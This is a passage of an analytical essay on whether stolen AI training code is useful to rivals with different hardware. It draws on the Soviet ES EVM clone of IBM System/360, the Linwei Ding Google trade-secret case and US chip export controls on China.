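An alternative to porting software is to build hardware that fits it. The Soviet Union tried this on a large scale in the late 1960s, when it began designing a family of computers to run programs written for IBM's System/360. The family was called ES EVM, the Russian initials for Unified System of Electronic Computers, and was popularly known as Ryad ("row" or "series").

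### Many kinds of machine and little software

The Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with about 16,000 in the United States, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). Most of the Soviet machines were for scientific calculation, and programs rarely worked on more than one model. The BESM-6, the country's most powerful computer, stored each text character in six bits, while the popular Minsk-32 used seven. Even machines of the same model could differ. Workers built the Ural-2 mostly by hand, and no two were exactly alike. Factories offered little service, so users repaired and altered their own machines, and these changes sometimes stopped standard programs from running.

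*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) explains that most Soviet programmers worked in machine language until the early 1970s, because the software that translates higher-level languages took up most of a computer's memory. Each computer centre wrote most of its own programs. In September 1969, the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn told a state committee that the country's software was roughly at the American level of 1960.

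IBM announced System/360 in 1964 as a family of large and small computers that all ran the same programs, so a customer who outgrew one model could buy a bigger one without rewriting any software. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers. The Soviet Union also had a family of computers, the Ural-11, -14 and -16, but these models were only partly compatible with one another, and the country made 325 of them.

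### The alternatives

The state plan for 1966 called for a new compatible family. Officials and designers considered four ways to get one.

| Option | Supporters | Main argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic design | Institutes that already had their own lines, including Sergei Lebedev's (BESM) and Bashir Rameev's (Ural) | Their designs could still be developed much further | Not chosen for the new family |
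| Co-operation with French companies | Mikhail Sulim, who ran the radio ministry's computer department, and the state science committee | Relations with France were better than with the United States | The French side produced no workable proposal |
| System 4 from Britain's ICL, or Siemens's similar 4004 | Rameev and Sulim, in 1969 | The Soviet Union could get the machines, and their makers were willing to help | Rejected in December 1969 |
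| IBM's System/360 | The Institute of Applied Mathematics, the project's chief designer Sergei Krutovskikh and others | It had the most software and the best documentation | Adopted |

Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Lebedev doubted the value of compatibility because he expected small and large computers to solve different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. This was plausible for scientific calculation but not for business records, which grow with the organisation that keeps them.

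A commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended the IBM design in January 1967, so that the new machines could use IBM's software. The dispute resumed in 1969, when Rameev proposed switching to the ICL and Siemens designs. Both companies built their machines under licence from the American firm RCA, which had based them on IBM's System/360. The choice was therefore between copying IBM without its help and copying a similar design with its makers' help. According to Levin's first essay on the Unified System, the licences would have cost less than IBM's, but the foreign currency to pay for them did not arrive in time. After the ministers and scientists decided to stay with IBM, Rameev and Sulim left the project.

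Accounts differ on how fairly the government weighed the domestic option. Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, chief designer of the ES computers from 1977 to 1990, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that nobody proposed an alternative in January 1967. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, conclude from declassified archives that the authorities ignored alternatives proposed by leading scientists. Przhijalkovskiy and Levin had both backed the IBM design, so the archives are probably the better evidence.

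By 1969 the project included Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. Its Soviet chairman put the workforce at 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers in 70 plants.

### What the engineers had to copy

*The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) describes the ES family as "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. Goodman's article of the following year more precisely calls it a functional duplication. The ES computers had the same instruction set, data formats and connections for peripherals as IBM's, but different circuits.

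This was enough because a program depends only on what each instruction does. For example, an instruction might add a number from memory to a number in one of the machine's 16 registers. The program works if the same code produces the same result, whatever circuits do the addition. IBM described its instructions in manuals for customers, and ordinary Soviet bookshops sold some of these manuals in translation.

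Soviet engineers had to do most of the design below the instruction set themselves. Many System/360 models carried out each instruction as a sequence of smaller steps, stored in a microprogram. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) explains that IBM's microprograms were practically useless on Soviet circuits, which ran at different speeds. The Soviet designers wrote their own, but they may have tried IBM's beforehand in the first model, the ES-1020, which could explain its early failures.

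The engineers copied many of the chips from a Texas Instruments series, but production problems forced them to change the circuits. Peripherals such as printers and disk drives were the weakest part of the system. In 1973, customers could order only about half of the announced types.

The programmers also needed a real IBM computer. In 1970 some of them travelled to East Germany to use one, and in 1971 the project's main institute in Moscow started up a second-hand System/360. Their two operating systems, DOS ES and OS ES, had all the main features of IBM's. According to the CIA, adapting IBM's systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Small hardware differences caused many faults, and the programmers had little experience of testing such large systems. The system messages stayed in English, so some computer operators had to work with a dictionary.

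The copies' ability to run Western software varied between models. An East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system and its applications without trouble, while Hungarian programmers failed to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020.

### Production and the lag behind IBM

Factories began producing the ES-1020 in 1972, about seven years after IBM's first System/360 machines. The second series followed IBM's System/370, which appeared in 1970 and 1971. The Soviet Union completed its models for that series in 1977 and 1978, again about seven years later.

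According to Przhijalkovskiy's production figures, the Soviet Union and Bulgaria built 1,025 machines up to 1975 and between 5,100 and 5,500 in each of the next three five-year periods. The total by 1997 was 16,919. That is more than four times the number of Minsk computers built, the most common Soviet machines of the previous generation, but less than half the number of System/360s that IBM had built by 1970.

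In 1980, the CIA expected the lag to grow. It estimated that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have general-purpose computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which would put them about 15 years behind.

The Polish ES-1032, completed in 1974, is good evidence of what caused the lag. It had the same architecture as the Soviet models, but its designers used Texas Instruments' own chip series, denser circuit boards and semiconductor memory.

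| | ES-1032 (Poland, 1974) | ES-1033 (Soviet Union, 1976) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 1 | 3 |
| Power supply | 23 kVA | 40 kVA |

The Soviet model came two years later and was only slightly faster, yet it needed three times as many cabinets and much more power. As Przhijalkovskiy points out, the shared architecture cannot explain this difference, so it must have come from the components. Soviet rules normally banned foreign parts that had no Soviet equivalent, and officials argued at length before admitting the Polish machine to the family.

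The component problem became worse. From 1976, the American company Amdahl and Japan's Fujitsu built computers with gate arrays, chips with a standard layout of many logic circuits that the maker connects to order. Soviet chip makers resisted producing them because a computer needed several hundred types in small numbers, which was unprofitable. The first ES computer with gate arrays passed its tests in 1988, but the factory chosen to make it refused.

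### Was it worth it?

The Soviet Union mainly gained software. Goodman estimates that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years on the programs that Ryad users could now use. The Ryad computers came with two operating systems and six programming languages, far more than earlier Soviet machines offered. Users could also exchange tapes and disks between Ryad machines from different factories, and by 1979 these machines made up about 72% of Soviet computers.

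The Soviet Union used far fewer Western applications than it had hoped. Many needed more memory than ES computers had, since factories were delivering only a little over half of what the plan required. There were too few people to adapt the programs, and many of the programs had been written for businesses unlike a Soviet enterprise. Goodman expected most computer centres to go on writing their own applications. Compatibility clearly solved the shortage of operating systems and programming languages, but it did much less to relieve the shortage of applications.

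Compatibility with IBM remained useful after the Soviet Union collapsed. When production of the ES computers ended in the 1990s, about 1,500 users replaced theirs with cheap second-hand IBM machines, and new Russian companies moved old ES programs to IBM hardware.

Copying IBM's hardware made the Soviet Union dependent on IBM's decisions. Soviet designers could copy a feature only after IBM had released it, and IBM was making copying harder by moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to respond by spying on IBM itself. IBM and the Soviet ministry held talks on legal co-operation from 1975, but the US government did not approve a deal, and the talks ended in 1979 after the invasion of Afghanistan.

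Critics also blame the decision for the loss of Soviet designs. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* chronicles many original machines and the people who built them. Some designs were lost, including the third-generation line that Minsk's engineers had planned but never built. But the BESM-6 stayed in production until 1983, and Lebedev's institute later developed the Elbrus supercomputers. The ES project mainly displaced domestic general-purpose computers, which had the least existing software.

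The lag itself is harder to blame on copying, because the Soviet Union was already far behind in 1967 and a domestic design would have had to use the same Soviet chips. A domestic design might have suited those chips better, but it would have had no ready-made software. Copying did guarantee that Soviet machines would start behind, because the work began only after IBM's design had succeeded.

### Could a rival copy a modern accelerator?

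Someone with stolen CUDA code could in principle build a chip that behaves like an Nvidia GPU, just as the Soviet Union copied IBM's hardware to run Western software. Three conditions helped the Soviet engineers, and they hold only partly today.

The Soviet Union's first gain from copying IBM's System/360 was a documented interface. IBM's customers could get operating systems and documentation that Soviet programmers could adapt. Nvidia publishes manuals for PTX, the closest counterpart to System/360's instruction set, but provides little documentation for the machine code that its GPUs execute. Much of the software that a training program calls, such as cuDNN, comes in compiled form. A rival copying a GPU would have to write its own compiler and replace many of Nvidia's libraries.

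System/360 was also stable. Its programs ran on System/370, so a copy seven years late could still use current software. PTX largely carries over between GPU generations, but the fastest kernels use instructions that change, as Nvidia's tensor-core instructions did between Hopper and Blackwell. The Soviet project took about five years from the commission's recommendation to production. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every two years, so a copy that took five years would be at least two generations behind. It could still run code stolen at the start of the project, which would not change, but by then public software might be better.

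The hardest part is making the chips. Soviet factories could use slower circuits because a payroll program only had to give the right answer in a reasonable time, but training code is valuable largely because it is fast. A kernel written for an H100 is designed around that chip's number of SMs and amount of fast memory. It might run correctly on a copy with fewer SMs but leave much of the chip idle, and it might not run at all on one with less fast memory. A close copy would need comparable manufacturing, memory and links between chips, and export controls restrict what China can buy to make one.

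Chinese makers of GPU-like chips follow a less demanding version of the Soviet approach. They imitate the way programmers use an Nvidia GPU but not its machine instructions, so developers can reuse much of their source code by recompiling it. Code that depends on the links between chips still needs extra work, as Moore Threads' version of DeepEP did.

Rewriting software has also become easier relative to building hardware since 1967. The Soviet Union redesigned its hardware because it could not feasibly rewrite IBM's software. AI agents can now port many ordinary kernels in hours, while a competitive accelerator takes years to design and requires some of the world's most advanced factories. For most rivals, changing the stolen code would take far less time and money than building a chip to run it.

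## What is stolen code worth to someone who cannot run it?

A rival with the wrong chips can port stolen code or, in principle, build chips to run it. The rival can also learn from reading the code. Source code describes a laboratory's training methods far more exactly than a paper does, and engineers can follow much of that description on any hardware that supports the same calculations.

### What reading reveals

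| In the code | What a reader learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number and width of the layers, the number of experts, how the router chooses among them | Whether the design suits the reader's own chips |
| Learning-rate schedule | Every value, exactly | Whether the values still work in a different number format |
| Data mixture weights | How often the model sees text from each dataset | What the datasets contain, if the files only name them |
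| Loss function | What the model learns to predict, and how much each term counts | How much each term improved the model |
| Stability fixes | Which operations caused trouble, and the laboratory's remedy | Whether the trouble also occurs on another chip |
| Comments | Why the programmers chose a method, and sometimes what they tried first | Whether the comment is still true |

A comment about a failed attempt can be worth more than the code next to it. In DeepSeek's test, scaling certain gradients in 128 × 128 blocks made training fail. A one-line warning against this could save a rival tens of thousands of GPU-hours. DeepSeek published this result, but a private codebase may record many failures that its owner never published.

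Other information only comes from running the code. Nobody can tell how fast a kernel is by reading its code. When Zhou and colleagues cut the time of one Ascend multiplication by two thirds, they had to measure the effect of each change. It is just as hard to tell by reading whether two versions agree numerically. Ant's engineers had both versions of their training software running, and their first checks still missed faults that later changed the loss.

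It is also hard to prove that a rewritten kernel is right without running the original. Engineers can write a simple program that does what they think the original does, and test the new kernel against that. But if they have misread the original, both programs will contain the same mistake, and the test will pass.

Few thieves would be limited to reading the code, because they could run the plain PyTorch parts on ordinary processors and consult any stored test results or training logs.

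### One DeepSeek kernel, read as a description

DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's matrix library, includes the kind of 8-bit multiplication that V3 used in training. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

Suppose one number in the result is the sum of 256 products. To fit the inputs into the 8-bit format, the software scales each group of 128 separately. In the first group, it multiplies the activations by 10,000 and the weights by 100, so the sum of the products is 1,000,000 times too large, and 600,000 represents 0.6. In the second group, it multiplies the activations by 2,000 and the weights by 100, so the sum is 200,000 times too large, and 80,000 represents 0.4. The kernel converts each partial sum before adding them, which gives 1.0. If it added the raw sums first, it would get 680,000, and dividing that by either group's factor would give the wrong answer.

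| Part of the kernel | Why it is there | On another chip |
|---|---|---|
| A scale for each small group of numbers | FP8 has a narrow range | Keep it for FP8, choose new scales for HiF8, drop it for BF16 |
| A separate partial sum for every 128 products | Each group has its own scale, and the H800 adds FP8 products imprecisely | Keep it wherever the groups have their own scales |
| Two groups of threads that take turns | One can multiply while the other moves its sums | Find another way to do both at once |
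| Tensor-core instructions and copies into shared memory | Hopper GPUs work this way | Replace them |

The first two rows describe the idea, which an engineer could write in a few lines of Python for any processor. What makes the kernel fast is in the last two rows, and it is useless on an Ascend chip or a TPU.

The second row also shows how a reader can misunderstand the code, because DeepSeek had two reasons for a single step. An engineer who knew only about the H800's imprecise addition might remove the step on a chip that adds in full 32-bit precision. The results would then be wrong, because the scales still differ between groups. DeepSeek's paper explains both reasons, but someone working from stolen code would depend on its comments.

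A reader who didn't know that V3's four-server cap was a response to the H800's network might copy it to hardware where it brings no benefit.

### RAND's argument about lasting value

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stealing an insight with stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters. Someone who steals the weights can use the model immediately, without doing any research. An insight gives what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can use it in several generations of models and adapt it to different infrastructure. On this view, an insight can be worth more than any single model, and a rival with different chips can still benefit from it.

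Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had obtained this technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, even though it would not have gained a finished model.

A stolen training recipe is most valuable to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Someone without these could still sell it to a better-equipped organisation or use it to solve one particular problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the damage from any theft.

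By their figures for the field as a whole, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of about 2.8 per year. In Shenzhen, tuning DeepSeek-V4's training software for Ascend raised its efficiency by a factor of 2.9. If a rival gained a full year's worth of better methods from a stolen design, but replaced its own well-tuned software with an untuned port of that design, the loss of efficiency would roughly cancel the gain.

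However, the rival could recover the loss by tuning the port, and it would keep the better methods. This lock-in mostly causes delay. How much the delay matters depends on the insight's "shelf life", Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' term for the time before others discover the same insight or find a better one. They expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If a port takes six months, an insight with a shelf life of three months is worthless to the rival by the time the code runs well.

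### Ten kilobytes a month

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) measures secrets in a way that makes hardware seem much less important. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop through that year. Dean ranks the information a laboratory has produced in the past month by usefulness and considers only the top 10 kilobytes (KB), which may be code or plain language. A laboratory counts as secure against a given type of attacker if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 KB of those 10 KB.

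Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 words of English or 250 lines of code. Dean assumes a leading model's weights take 2 terabytes and says stealing secrets requires about a million times less data. But the forecast's own figures, 1 KB and 2 terabytes, give a factor of two billion.

Text this short can leak in many ways. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees of a leading American laboratory had fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce secrets from memory. Conversations can also be targets. Prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

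If the most valuable secrets are this short, hardware lock-in protects few of them. V3's whole learning-rate schedule and its method of balancing load among experts each fit in 300 characters, and neither depends on a particular chip. Most chip-dependent code, such as communication kernels, is far too long to fit in 10 KB.

But Dean's measure is a definition for a security forecast, which gives no evidence of how much of a month's progress the top 10 KB contains. The definition also does not exclude information about hardware. In a month when engineers are struggling with wrong results on a new chip, the most useful information may be about that chip.

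The measure also covers only the latest month, so it is little help in judging what the code is worth to someone who lacks all the earlier work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights range from tricks that can be explained in a few sentences to training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. ByteDance's fault-handling system has about 40,000 lines. At 40 characters per line, that is 1.6 megabytes, equal to 13 years' worth under Dean's measure.

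DeepSeek reportedly failed to train R2 on Ascend chips, which is the best evidence against the idea that short secrets are enough. DeepSeek already knew its own training recipe, so a lack of that knowledge can't explain the failure, though the actual cause is unclear.

The value of a short secret depends mainly on whether the rival already has a training system that works on its own chips. ByteDance, Huawei and DeepSeek all have one. Such a company can enter a better learning-rate schedule in a configuration file in minutes, so hardware lock-in offers almost no protection. A rival without a working system would gain little from 10 KB of advice on improving one.

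### The theft of Google's documents

The best-documented theft of this kind took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer hired in 2019, worked on systems that connect thousands of TPUs or Nvidia GPUs. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, he copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

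More than 2,000 of these pages contained trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what they covered:

- the design of Google's TPU chips and systems, and of its GPU systems
- the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer
- a network card that Google designed for itself

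The Wire China, a news site, describes the files as text and screenshots that Ding had copied from Google's internal network into notes. Ding therefore seems to have had many documents to read but no working codebase. Most of the documents covered the most hardware-dependent parts of a training system, such as chips and cluster software, so the case is a poor test of how useful a stolen learning-rate schedule or data mixture would be.

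The number of pages is a bad measure of value. At about 2 KB of text per page, the pages with trade secrets would hold several hundred times as much as Dean's 10 KB. But Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the defence told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Documents that so many people could open were probably not Google's most sensitive secrets.

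While still at Google, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In a slide shown at an event in Beijing in November 2023, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to "domestic conditions", which in effect meant porting it. An earlier business plan had called for Nvidia A100 or H100 chips, so at that stage Ding and his partner meant to apply what he had learned at Google to hardware Google had not designed.

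### Conviction, partial acquittal and sanctions

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to order a new trial. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports.

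On 20 August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the other seven. Espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so, and the judge found too little evidence of either, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling.

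On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing the conviction.

The US government sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names them as Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, an investment firm that had backed it; and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. The law behind the sanctions covers those who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not they have built anything with the secrets.

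### What did Ding build?

Ding apparently built nothing that worked. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time. To get into MiraclePlus's start-up programme, Ding submitted a video of a product, but prosecutors said the video showed him explaining technology that Google had built. By November 2023 he was presenting a list of nine partners and prospective customers. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers, in asking for a light sentence, cited the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product.

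The documents may have been more useful for raising money. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding uploaded more of them when investors asked for technical details. The defence denied that he had used them at all, and The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone.

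Experts at the trial disagreed about what a reader could do with the documents. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build. Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, said that nobody could use them to copy Google's data-centre technology. *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* (Miller, 2026) reports that Novak thought some of the information would be valuable to competitors. *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the defence expert considered that value "minimal".

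The two sides' main claims can both be true. A description of a finished system can save an experienced team years of bad decisions and still leave out most of what the team would need to build it. But each side had paid or called its own experts, and no one tested either claim by trying to build something from the documents.

Two rejections Ding received in China suggest that knowledge of Google's systems was hard to use elsewhere. According to a recruiter, one company was concerned that Google employees might not adapt well to other companies because Google had developed most of its infrastructure itself. Later, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down Ding and his partner because their pitch did not explain in enough depth how they would build the system.

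Ding's failure is only weak evidence that the documents were worthless. About a month after the Beijing presentation, Google discovered what he was doing, and federal agents searched his home a week later. He had almost no staff and, as far as the public record shows, no large cluster. He therefore lacked at least two things that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider necessary: computing power and engineers. A large laboratory that already trained models on thousands of chips could have compared the same documents with its own system and copied whatever was better.

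## Do chip export controls make stolen training code less useful?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. Its aim is to limit China's computing power, but the controls might also reduce the value of stolen code:

1. Export controls push Chinese developers from Nvidia GPUs to other chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend.
2. Code written for Nvidia GPUs costs more to use on other chips.
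3. Export controls therefore reduce what a Chinese rival gains by stealing that code.

### Who makes this argument?

The conclusion is an inference that does not appear in the US government's announcements of the controls or in expert testimony to Congress about them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, announced the newest rule in November 2026. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computers abroad, and the announcement does not mention stolen software (BIS, 2026).

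Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology comes closest to arguing that export controls make stolen training code less useful. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says that stolen chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to leading-edge chip factories. The argument is weaker for code, because engineers can rewrite code for another chip, whereas a leading-edge design needs a leading-edge factory. Toner also notes that algorithmic secrets often take the form of a few sentences, and secrets that short need little porting to other chips.

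Andrew Lohn, who works at the same centre, told a congressional commission that China may want to steal model weights, training know-how and chips. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) treats these as separate problems with separate remedies. But they are connected for a thief, who could run stolen Nvidia code on smuggled Nvidia GPUs.

In *DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks the controls can still help the United States stay ahead on two conditions: preventing large-scale smuggling, and holding back Huawei and its chip manufacturer, SMIC. Allen was not writing about stolen code, but the same conditions matter for it. Smuggling weakens the first step of the argument that the controls make stolen code less useful, and good software for Huawei's chips weakens the second.

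### What the rules have allowed

The export rules have changed several times, but for most of the period since 2022 they have left Chinese companies with access to at least one Nvidia chip that can run code written for the H100.

| Period | Best Nvidia chip the US allowed | Code written for H100s |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | Runs, but slower links call for a different parallelism plan |
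| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | Runs, at about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic rate |
| From January 2026, with a licence | H200 | Runs at about the same arithmetic rate, with more memory |

The H20 became legal again in July 2025, but China then restricted its import, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes.

The January 2026 rule covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS used to refuse licences for them by default but now decides case by case, and the US government takes a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to Huamani and Rugaber (2026) in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

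Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. At $25,000 or more each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with rented computing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted from there. The rule also removes the export category for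 AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 trained for 57 days on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic rate as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 750 chips. The threshold would therefore affect any large training run, but a run like V3's would still be possible below it.

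### How much of China's computing power is still Nvidia's?

The most detailed estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak 8-bit rate divided by an H100's.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | About 95% |
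| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Nearly all |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | None |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Probably most |

By these figures, Nvidia chips provide about 49% of the computing power inside China. Counting rented capacity raises the share to about 67% if all the rented chips are Nvidia's. The figures leave out the H200s approved in 2026.

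Smuggling is one of the most uncertain parts of this estimate. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods:

- It added up publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for chips that may not have reached China and for smuggling that nobody detected. This gave about 530,000.
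- It multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips a dealer typically sells. This gave about 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI guesses is around 25%. It also depends on one case that accounts for half the alleged total. Prosecutors in that case accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

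Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is used instead of ChinaTalk's, Nvidia's share is about 54% inside China and 70% when rented capacity is included.

These figures probably understate Nvidia's share of China's useful training capacity, because they count every chip at its peak rate, and Allen says a lack of compatible software keeps the use of Ascend chips low. On the other hand, Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips.

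ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This objection seems weak, because the chips in a cluster have to exchange data quickly with one another, but the engineers only have to send code and receive results. The new rule on rented computing is a more serious obstacle. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

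The first step of the argument is still partly right, because Chinese companies have moved towards other chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia supplied 55% of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025, and Chinese companies 41%. Nvidia says its share was 95% before the controls. These figures count cards without adjusting for their speed.

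### When the thief already has Nvidia chips

Whether a thief can gather enough Nvidia chips for one training run matters more than Nvidia's share of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has Nvidia chips equal to about 890,000 H100s. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, so China has enough for more than 50 clusters of that size. However, many companies own these chips, and H20s provide about a quarter of the computing power.

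A company with both Nvidia and Ascend chips can run stolen code on the Nvidia chips and use Ascend for other work. DeepSeek reportedly divided its work similarly after the failure with R2. Allen cites SemiAnalysis's claim that DeepSeek and its parent company had 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including 10,000 H100s, which no Chinese company could legally buy. If that is right, DeepSeek would have had little trouble with hardware incompatibility when running code stolen from a laboratory that trained on H100s.

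Published code can show which chips a company uses. In a 2024 study, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined the training code that the Chinese company Tencent had released with its Hunyuan-Large model. They narrowed down the possible chips in three steps:

1. The code calls NCCL, which works only on Nvidia GPUs.
2. It uses BF16, which Nvidia's GPUs have supported only since the generation of the A100.
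3. It turns on a feature that lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly, which Nvidia offers only on data-centre GPUs.

This left the A100, the H100, the H20 and a few similar chips as candidates. The code could not show which of them Tencent had used, but the project's description named the H20. An engineer could read stolen code the same way to find out which chips it needs.

Gupta and colleagues call hardware-based controls futile, partly because Tencent trained a strong model on the H20, a chip the rules allowed. They put the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, but its peak arithmetic rate is only about 15% of the H100's. Tencent's model shows that training on H20s is possible, but a run would need six or seven times as many H20s as H100s to finish in the same time.

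The controls give more protection to code written for newer chips. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100, so it cannot run kernels that use the tensor-core instructions introduced with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A company that can buy only H200s would have to rewrite those kernels. Smuggling weakens this protection too. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were Blackwells.

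Code for Google's TPUs would need porting even if China could buy any Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk finds no TPUs in China, but attributes this to Google tying them to its own platform, not to export controls.

### Fewer chips of any kind

Export controls also limit how many chips a rival has. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Huawei cannot easily fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough fast memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reaches a similar figure of 4%, even assuming Huawei makes two million AI chips that year.

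This scarcity of chips makes some stolen code less useful, whatever chip it was written for. A recipe for a training run on 100,000 GPUs is of limited use to a company with 10,000, even if all the code works.

But a shortage of chips makes other secrets more valuable to steal. If a stolen method halves the computing power needed for a run, it is worth as much to the thief as doubling the number of chips. A company under export controls may be unable to buy more chips instead, so the controls could increase the incentive to steal such methods. Many of them, such as better learning-rate schedules, do not depend on the chip.

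### Controls also pay for the alternative

The main objection to the second step is that porting can get easier over time. Chinese companies that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have a reason to improve the software for Huawei's chips.

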